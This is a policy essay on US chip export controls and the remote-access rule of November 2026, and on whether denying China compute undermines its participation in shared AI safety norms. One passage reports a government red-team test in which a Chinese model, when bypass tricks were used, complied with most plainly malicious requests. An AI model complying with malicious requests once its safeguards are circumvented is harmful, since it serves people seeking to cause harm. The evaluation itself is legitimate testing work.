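# Exclusion from compute access and Chinese participation in shared AI safety norms

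## What China is denied and what it is asked to join

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. Over the same period, governments and AI companies have drawn up shared commitments on testing AI systems, reporting incidents and limiting dangerous uses. Many of the people behind those commitments want China to take part because Chinese laboratories build some of the world's strongest models. Chinese officials and a number of scholars argue that the two aims conflict, because a state that cannot get a technology has less reason to accept rules from the states that withhold it. Whether they are right depends partly on how states have responded in the past to being kept out of a technology or an international group.

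### Chips and licences

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous volume of text, code and images through a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correcting those numbers slightly after each batch until the output improves. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that thousands of specialised chips must work together for weeks or months. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes far less computation per question but continues for as long as people use the model. "Compute" is the processing power needed for both. A laboratory short of compute trains smaller models, tries fewer ideas and serves fewer customers. It can use weaker chips up to a point, but it then needs more chips and more electricity, and it loses time as the chips pass data to one another.

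Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, an American company whose designs TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. Washington restricts them through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, defines the controlled chips by their performance and names the destinations and uses that need a licence. Sellers must apply before shipping, and BIS can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. BIS also announces which chips it will normally refuse to license and which it will consider case by case. The same rules apply to chips made in Taiwan, because American law covers foreign goods produced with American technology.

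Licensing officers consider the chip, the buyer and the use, and no American chip rule offers China a licence in return for an AI safety commitment. The policy is therefore compute denial (stopping a country from buying advanced AI chips, making them or renting them abroad) rather than conditional access, in which a state gets the technology if it accepts the rules.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

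The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips that exceeded set levels of both processing performance and link speed to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links. On 17 October 2023 BIS extended the controls to such chips by dropping the link-speed test and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 and fast memory, a combination that suits inference better than training.

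US policy on the H20 reversed twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20 and were discouraging Chinese firms from buying it. The Biden administration had also issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the "AI Diffusion Rule", in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), nonetheless sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls.

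The largest easing was for the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, with a TPP of about 15,800. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 the US began to review applications one by one, subject to security conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the US imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

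All this time, Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not import. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips and lease them to a laboratory in Beijing. The Chinese magazine Caijing reported in August, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risk for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute is rising"), that many firms trained their models abroad and ran them at home. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of using a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand to train its model Kimi K3. The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to treat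 remote access like a physical export.

BIS acted before the Senate did, with a rule dated 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based, or with a parent company based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million TPP, added up across linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of the leading laboratories. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is American. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical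 shipments. The rule applies according to where a company or its parent is based, so a Chinese laboratory cannot become exempt by adopting better safety practices.

Beijing objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two governments, and neither mentioned AI safety.

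### What Chinese companies can still get

China still cannot legally buy Nvidia's most advanced chips or its Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that many in Congress think even the current rules are too loose and are drafting tougher ones. Chips below the control thresholds are legal, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of one such model, the RTX Pro 5500, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The ten approved buyers may also buy the H200, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that these shipments had stopped, and AsiaOne notes that she gave no reason.

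One likely reason is the Chinese government's own import policy. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips lawfully shipped there have already met American export requirements. Beijing has let some chips through, about 10,000 each for several large internet companies. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in all, for training, and wanted firms to use Chinese processors for inference. On this account, the motive is to avoid deeper dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Demand from the companies is strong, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland,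 about three times the price a year earlier. China's own policy therefore accounts for part of its shortage, though Beijing probably would not have adopted that policy without the earlier American controls.

Chinese companies can still rent compute below the threshold, or above it with a licence. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may also build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. Smuggling supplies additional compute. Nanos and his co-authors, who sell data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of the mismatch, as they acknowledge, arises because China counts goods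 by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, is hard to explain without AI chips.

### How much the denial bites

Chinese laboratories are not far behind, judging by their published models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka puts the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither estimate includes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

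Chinese developers kept the gap to three months with help from rented American chips and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, so the short gap does not prove that the controls do nothing. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since it lets a developer draw on capabilities that a rival has already paid for. Both forms of help are now weaker. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) gives figures showing that compute rented abroad makes up an estimated 23 per cent of China's total in 2026, and that two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia. Roughly 15 per cent of all Chinese compute is therefore in the region where the new rule has the most effect. Domestic chips cannot quickly replace it. Garcia Herrero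 estimates that two leading chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so a buyer needs between two and four of them to replace one H100. Their makers also compete with phone and car companies for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it thinks the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another laboratory, Z.AI, has missed its November date for a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. If each Moonshot model arrives three months behind the frontier,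 releasing every six months leaves the company roughly nine months behind just before its next model appears, while releasing once a year leaves it roughly fifteen months behind. Models from other Chinese laboratories would fill some of the gaps. These are forecasts, though, and existing rental contracts have until February, so nobody has yet measured the rule's effect.

### Three kinds of exclusion

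Shared AI safety norms are commitments on testing, reporting and limiting dangerous AI that are meant to apply across countries. Governments issue declarations at AI summits. Companies pledge to test their models for dangerous abilities and to say in advance what they will do if they find them. Some states have safety institutes, public bodies that test models, and have joined them in an international network. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where all its members can discuss governance, and the American and Chinese governments also have channels of their own. Very little of this is binding law and no inspectorate enforces it, so states take part only as far as they find it useful.

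People who say that China is "excluded" from AI can mean three things. They may mean that it cannot buy, make or rent the technology. They may mean that it has no seat in a body such as a supplier club, a group of states that hold a technology and agree on whom to sell it to. Or they may mean that it has a seat but did not help write the rules, because the other members settled them before it joined or drafted the text without it.

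These conditions often occur separately. Singapore is a founding member of the network of safety institutes, yet since 19 November most of its companies have needed an American licence to buy advanced chips. China was not among the network's founders, but it has attended AI summits while under chip controls. The remedies also differ, since attending a summit does not get a country chips, and buying H200s does not give it a say in drafting standards. Selling China chips ought to help if the lack of them is what keeps it away from shared norms, but would change little if authorship matters more. Access may not be all Beijing wants, since it has turned down a good deal of what was on offer, as the chips in Hong Kong show.

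A state that others have shut out can later join the regime (the rules, institutions and habits by which states govern the issue), on the original terms or better ones. It can stay outside and rely on its outside option, which is whatever it can get without joining. Or it can build a parallel institution, a new body covering ground that an existing one covers or claims. In AI, the obvious candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and its partners founded in Shanghai in July 2026. A government can do several of these at once, so China can sign a summit declaration one month and recruit members for WAICO the next. Observers can therefore infer little from a signature until they know what the state could already do without the regime when it signed, and what it got in return.

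## The argument that denial weakens China's reasons to join, and the replies

Chinese officials and scholars make two claims about the American chip controls. The milder one is that Washington contradicts itself by withholding chips from China while asking it to cooperate on AI safety. The stronger one is that a country cut off from a technology will be less willing to accept rules on its use. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because governments often cooperate with states whose conduct they resent.

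### What Chinese officials say

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short list of principles that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in October 2023, says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also calls for risk-based testing, AI that always remains under human control, and talks within the United Nations on a new governing institution. International Business Times noted that the statement came a day after Washington extended its chip controls to the A800 and H800. Beijing had probably drafted it earlier, but the original controls were already a year old, and they fit the words about coercive measures better than any other policy.

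The plan China released at its World AI Conference in July 2025 is milder. In the text Xinhua published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Beijing asks countries to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers", to share information on threats and to treat the United Nations as the main channel for governance. The plan does not mention chip controls.

Xi Jinping was more pointed a year later in his speech to the same conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He said that countries must keep AI under human control and asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He added that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*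 (2026), omits the remark about a solo performance but keeps the sentence on national security. Foreign reporters took that sentence as a reference to the American restrictions, as in Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

None of these texts makes China's part in safety work conditional on getting chips. Xi asked for human control without attaching any condition. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, while the controls were in force, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, likewise proposed that the two countries "check brakes before setting off". Official silence does not settle whether denial lowers China's willingness to join, since a president who refused safety rules until he got chips would look irresponsible abroad and dependent at home. But evidence that it does would have to come from outside the official documents.

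### Who makes the stronger claim

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, came closer to the prediction. It warned that safety talks could become one more attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, concludes that Chinese officials have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls with "national security" and fear that it will use "AI safety" in the same way.

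The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarises an essay that Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, published during Trump's visit. Cai supports exchanges on incident reports and on methods of testing models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also says AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Selling China more chips would not address her main objection, which is about who writes the rules.

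According to the same newsletter, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post complained that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms" just when the world needs cooperation. Such complaints are about obstruction by others and aren't statements that China itself will hold back.

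Xiao Qian, who helps to run a research centre on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes closest to making this argument. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that China widely sees the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive system of rules and believes that Washington's talk of security conceals a strategy of containment. Each side therefore asks whether any joint project gives the other an advantage. According to Xiao, Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomats more often expect trust to come before cooperation. On the latter view, a measure that destroys trust also destroys the conditions for accepting rules. Xiao still recommends narrow cooperation on accidents and misuse, which she thinks requires only a shared understanding of the risks.

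Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made this argument bluntly to his colleague Chris McGuire in a 2026 podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said that in 2022 Washington had to choose between treating China as the threat and recruiting it to help keep AI from terrorists and rogue states. If Washington made China the enemy and took away its chips, he argued, China would "obviously" not help with that effort.

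### How denial could make joining less attractive

States that join an international regime usually get some benefit besides its rules. Mallaby's model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries that agreed not to build the bomb could have civilian nuclear power. He wants the United States and China to supply AI to any country that agrees not to release dangerous models for anyone to download. If Washington rules out chips for China in advance, a safety regime has one less benefit to offer it. That loss is somewhat hypothetical, though, because no AI safety body has promised its members chips.

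The controls also affect how Beijing reads American statements about safety. McGuire, who handled technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, says the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible over China". Beijing is therefore right that the controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI. This doesn't show that American safety concerns are a cover for that aim, but some Americans have made it easy to suspect that they are. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development on safety grounds. He also wrote that the United States should slow China's progress and keep the chip restrictions, and that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering"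 would disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A commentary from Fudan University observed that Amodei's proposals overlap closely with his company's commercial interests.

A limit on AI development affects a leader and a follower differently, depending largely on how negotiators write it. A freeze at each country's present level keeps the follower behind for as long as the agreement lasts, while a fixed ceiling lets the follower advance until it reaches the ceiling, so the leader gives up more. China should therefore dislike a freeze but could favor a ceiling. Compute denial weakens this distinction, because a country that cannot get enough chips to reach the ceiling stays behind under either rule. An agreement that looks equal on paper can then look to Beijing like a way to make China's lag permanent.

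Denial also encourages China to fund alternatives. Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (April 2026) says that tighter controls are speeding up the country's efforts to build its own technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) disputes how much this matters. It points out that Beijing began its large subsidies for chipmaking years before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic has the stronger argument on chips for now. But a country can also build alternative institutions, which need diplomats and money far more than advanced chips. China founded one such institution, WAICO, while its laboratories were short of compute.

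### A simple model of the decision

A small calculation helps to show which of these effects matter most. Suppose that a state joins a regime if

S + V − C − O + (access if in − access if out) > 0.

S is the extra safety the state gets by joining, for instance because other members warn it of accidents or accept limits they would otherwise refuse. V is the value of having a voice in the rules. C is the cost of the limits the state accepts. O is its outside option, excluding access to the technology, which is counted separately in the brackets. The numbers below are invented and show only how the terms combine.

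| Situation | S | V | C | O | Access in − out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Chips denied whether or not China joins | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The same denial, with mistrust | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mistrust, and China builds alternatives | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Mistrust, but members get chips worth 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | +4 | +3 |

In this model, denial alone doesn't affect China's decision, even if losing the chips hurts it badly, because it loses them whether or not it joins the regime. Denial can still affect the decision by changing the other terms. If Beijing concludes that Washington will dominate the regime, V falls from 2 to 1, and if it suspects that the limits are meant to hold it back, C rises from 5 to 6. Together, these changes move China from narrowly choosing to join to staying out. Alternatives that make staying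 out more attractive lower the total further.

The same cancellation applies when Washington relaxes the controls. The H200 sales it has allowed since January 2026 carry no condition on AI safety norms, so they give China no direct reason to accept such norms. The sales could help indirectly by reducing mistrust. In the model, supply alone does not lead China to join, just as denial alone does not keep it out, although advocates of freer chip trade sometimes argue as though supply would be enough.

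Conditional access, by contrast, would give China a net gain from joining. Chips worth 4, reserved for members, raise the total from −1 to +3 even though the mistrust remains. But Beijing would discount such an offer. Washington reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025, and if Chinese leaders saw an even chance of being cut off again, the chips would be worth only 2 to them and the total would be +1. On the American side, McGuire asks how far anyone could trust China to keep its end of the bargain once it had the hardware. If a member can break the rules and keep the chips, the chips are in effect a gift. Whether the two governments could negotiate "chips for safety" therefore depends partly on whether each can check what the other is doing.

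### Whether the mistrust came first

If the argument depends on mistrust, it also depends on the controls having caused much of it. McGuire denies that they did. He says Biden's officials considered working with China in 2022 but decided against it, partly because Chinese leaders saw arms control as a tactic the United States had used against the Soviet Union to win the Cold War. If Beijing already held that view before the controls, there was little trust to lose, and the chance for cooperation that Mallaby thinks was lost never existed.

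McGuire was in the White House at the time, so his account of American thinking has some authority. His account of Chinese thinking is less reliable, and he is defending a policy he helped to make. Mallaby replied that on a recent trip to Beijing and Hangzhou he had found academics and company heads seriously debating how to make AI models act as people intend. Xiao recalls better relations for much of the past decade, when Chinese and American researchers met at the same conferences. She writes that early agreement on principles such as meaningful human control grew out of those contacts.

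Both could be right, since researchers can get along while their governments do not. Xiao's history partly supports McGuire, because she traces the decline to a gradual change in how Washington saw AI, first as a general-purpose technology, then as a core matter of national competition, and then as one of national security. The chip controls were one result of that change. Removing them without changing the rest of the policy would probably restore only part of the trust.

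### If safety is in China's own interest

McGuire also replies to Mallaby that China has its own reasons to avoid disaster. He argues that no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build, so the United States need not give China, its chief adversary, chips in exchange for doing what China should want to do anyway. Xiao agrees that the two countries share this interest, writing in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that neither gains from a future in which small groups can acquire abilities that once required a state laboratory.

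There is a fair amount of evidence that Chinese institutions take the risks seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that China's new safety association, CnAISDA, had raised the standing of experts who "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced models grew by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by Thorbecke. To register a generative AI service, companies must document the sources of their training data, file emergency plans and pass tests covering 31 listed risks, as an article in Lawfare explains. Those tests are for content safety, which in a one-party state includes political censorship as well as protection from harm.

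Chinese developers' practice lags behind the concern. By Concordia's count, only five of the country's ten leading developers reported any safety results with a new model in the year before September 2026. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In those tests, a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

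An interest in safety is also different from an interest in joining. China can test its own models and punish its own companies without signing anything, so those gains are part of its outside option. S covers only what China cannot get alone, such as an early warning from an American laboratory or American restraint that depends on Chinese restraint. If other countries would take the same precautions whatever China did, S could be close to zero even for a government that cared deeply about safety. The main weakness in McGuire's answer is that it gives a good reason to expect Chinese safety rules but a weaker one to expect China to participate in shared rules.

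The answer works best for agreements that require each side to give up little. McGuire's example is the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States cooperated quietly with Moscow on this technology, he says, because neither side wanted a stolen weapon or a rogue officer. The devices don't limit either side's arsenal. A similar agreement on AI might have S at 2, V at 1 and C at 1, for a total of +2. If mistrust halves V and raises C by a fifth, as in the table, the total is still +1.3.

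The two presidents' agreement in September 2026 fits this pattern. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Denial is therefore more likely to prevent demanding commitments, such as limits on training or inspections of data centres, than exchanges of information.

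### Whether different people can deny and engage

Another group of replies accepts that denial causes resentment and proposes to keep it away from safety work. Zilan Qian, who writes on AI policy, discussed the question in an exchange with the newsletter Silicon Ranch. In *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, she argued that Americans who treat the two as one thing damage the cause of safety in China and elsewhere, according to the summary in Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*. She described American researchers who presented their work on export controls to Chinese colleagues, or assumed that those colleagues supported the policy, and asked why anyone would expect a person from China to help with it. "Your butt decides your head", she wrote, meaning that people's opinions follow from their own situation.

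Silicon Ranch accepts the anecdotes and attributes what they describe to a mistake in the American researchers' reasoning. The researchers assume that everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe and that one is less likely if fewer countries hold powerful AI, so they conclude that everybody should support controls that reduce the number of holders. They overlook that people who agree there should be few holders can still disagree bitterly about which countries those should be. Silicon Ranch argues that the controls reduce the danger to the world but also create winners and losers, and that Americans should expect the losers to object.

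The newsletter then argues for dividing the work. The US government and RAND, a policy research institute, can work on controls while Concordia AI and METR, which tests AI models, talk to Chinese developers. A Chinese laboratory may come to trust an organisation that has nothing to do with chips. Silicon Ranch ranks this combination first, controls alone second and engagement alone third.

The division has worked tolerably well for researchers. According to Thorbecke, Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions since 2023, all while the controls were in force. But Xiao reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some worry an honest technical discussion could make later travel harder.

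Having different bodies handle export controls and safety cooperation works much less well for commitments between states, because METR cannot sign a treaty and any regime China joins with the United States is an agreement with the government that runs the export controls, whichever department sends the negotiators. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington issued its rule on remote access on 19 November, and the two governments had promised to hold their next meeting on AI by that month. Some private bodies cannot separate the roles either. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls and also supports talks with Chinese experts, and Amodei argued for both in a single essay.

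Silicon Ranch in turn concedes Qian's point that stopping China from developing frontier models "unnecessarily" hampers engagement, because it considers current models well below the threshold of danger. It favors blocking chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The November rule went in the opposite direction.

### Whether an American lead gives leverage

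Supporters of tighter controls often reply that denial makes Chinese cooperation more likely. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, credited America's lead for the talks agreed in May 2026. According to Domino Theory, a news site, he said he did not think the two sides would be having "the same discussions" if China had been so far ahead. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that prospects for engagement are best when that lead is large. McGuire wants to pair narrow safety talks with stricter controls, so that the United States could write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

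Anthropic also argues that companies and governments in a close race will skip precautions for fear of falling behind. That is plausible, and if true, the controls have a safety benefit that does not require China to join anything, but it does little to explain why China would join.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, challenged Anthropic on that gap, writing that the company's paper does not explain how deeper engagement on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He expects public claims that Chinese progress comes from loopholes and theft to make technical talks harder. The objection is a good one, because a larger American lead could affect Beijing in either direction. It could make Beijing more anxious about being left outside, which would lower O, but it could equally make any limit look like a permanent freeze, which would raise C. Anthropic gives no example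 of a wider lead making the follower more willing to accept rules.

The May 2026 agreement does not settle the question either. It came while the United States was ahead, as Bessent says, but also four months after Washington had begun to review H200 sales. Someone who thinks that relaxing the controls improves relations can therefore also cite the agreement as evidence.

Mallaby draws the opposite conclusion from the idea of leverage. In an interview reported by Domino Theory, he called the controls "an act of aggression" and said that Washington should consider loosening them in return for a pact on AI safety. McGuire suspects that Beijing wants talks in order to win such concessions and close the gap. Thorbecke rejects the trade on the grounds that chip access should not be exchanged for promises about risks that threaten everyone. Of the three, only Mallaby proposes using the chips as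 leverage in the ordinary sense, because a restriction can influence China's decision only if China's decision can change the restriction, which McGuire does not intend to allow.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The American political scientist Lloyd Gruber described another way to bring in an unwilling state. In *Ruling the World* (2000), he argued that governments sometimes join institutions that leave them worse off than before. If a group of powerful states goes ahead alone, the others can no longer keep the earlier situation they preferred, and they join if being left out would be worse. One of his examples is Mexico, whose leaders had been content without a North American trade agreement. After Canada and the United States signed one in 1988, Canada could draw investment and export business away from Mexico, so Mexico sought an agreement too.

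In the table's case with mistrust, joining is worth −1 to China (4 + 1 − 6). If the other members impose a penalty on outsiders that lowers O from 0 to −3, China joins, because −1 is better than −3 and the total comes to +2. It is still worse off than it was before the regime existed. Observers would learn from such a signature that China had no better choice, and they should expect it to press for new terms as soon as it had one.

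Gruber's theory supports the present controls less than it might seem to. The pressure on Mexico worked because Mexico could relieve it by joining. Chinese companies face the chip restrictions whatever China does about safety, so the restrictions hurt China without making it worse off outside a safety regime than inside one. To create similar pressure, Washington would have to lift part of the penalty for members, which is conditional access again, or add a new penalty for nonmembers, such as closing markets to AI models from countries that refuse shared tests.

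The powerful states must also be able to manage without the state they are pressuring. Canada and the United States could run a trade agreement without Mexico, but an AI safety regime without China would leave out the makers of the best downloadable models, which anyone can copy and strip of safeguards. Beijing knows this when it decides how long to hold out.

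## US-China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The two governments' talks on AI are the most direct test of whether chip controls block safety cooperation, because Beijing could have refused to talk until Washington lifted the controls. Instead, Chinese and American officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026. The two countries' presidents also agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 that their governments should have a way to contact each other about AI incidents. These results are modest, though, and the two governments went more than two years between dedicated talks on AI.

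### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting came out of a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, a month after Washington had extended its chip controls to the A800 and H800. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. The Chinese government's published summary of the meeting, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists Chinese officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, so the Chinese could object to them directly.

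The United States and China used their first dialogue on AI to criticize each other. China "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI, according to a readout of the talks. The Americans complained about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. A White House spokeswoman did not explain what misuse she meant. Both governments nevertheless called the discussion constructive.

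Analysts disagree about what China wanted from the talks. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. On this account, chip controls took the place of safety on the Chinese agenda. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests instead that Beijing saw AI much as it had seen climate change, as a subject on which the two countries could cooperate to steady the whole relationship. Chip controls were then one grievance in a meeting that Beijing wanted for its own sake. This reading would also explain why a diplomat for North America was in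 charge rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI.

The governments issued no joint statement and announced no joint project. China wanted the United Nations to lead in writing global rules, which the United States did not endorse. But neither government had expected concrete results, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The lack of results is therefore weak evidence that the chip controls did any damage. RSIS predicted that the controls would remain a source of friction in later rounds, and warned that talks on AI could not be fully separated from the wider relationship.

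### The nuclear statement and the long gap

Earlier in May 2024, an American official had urged China to match a 2022 US commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China came close to doing so six months later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima. The White House announced that Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

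The broad chip controls were then two years old, so they had not stopped Beijing from accepting a norm that Washington had asked for. But neither country had to give up a warhead or admit an inspector, and no government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. In the earlier model, the cost of joining (C) was close to zero, so even a very suspicious government could accept it.

The two governments had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks, but none followed. In September 2026, Xiao described the Geneva talks as the most recent official dialogue and found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without another.

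American politics accounts for much of the delay. RSIS warned in 2024 that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. Geopolitechs writes that the administration was "relatively lukewarm" about them after Trump returned to office, and that negotiations between the two countries centred on chips and compute. The gap was largely due to Washington's lack of interest, rather than to China becoming less willing to cooperate because it was denied compute. The controls may still have done harm by taking up the time of officials who could otherwise have discussed safety.

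### The restart in Beijing and Washington

By the spring of 2026, American models had become good enough at hacking to worry the US government. Singer notes that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said they had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the aim was a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors", but Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put up guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

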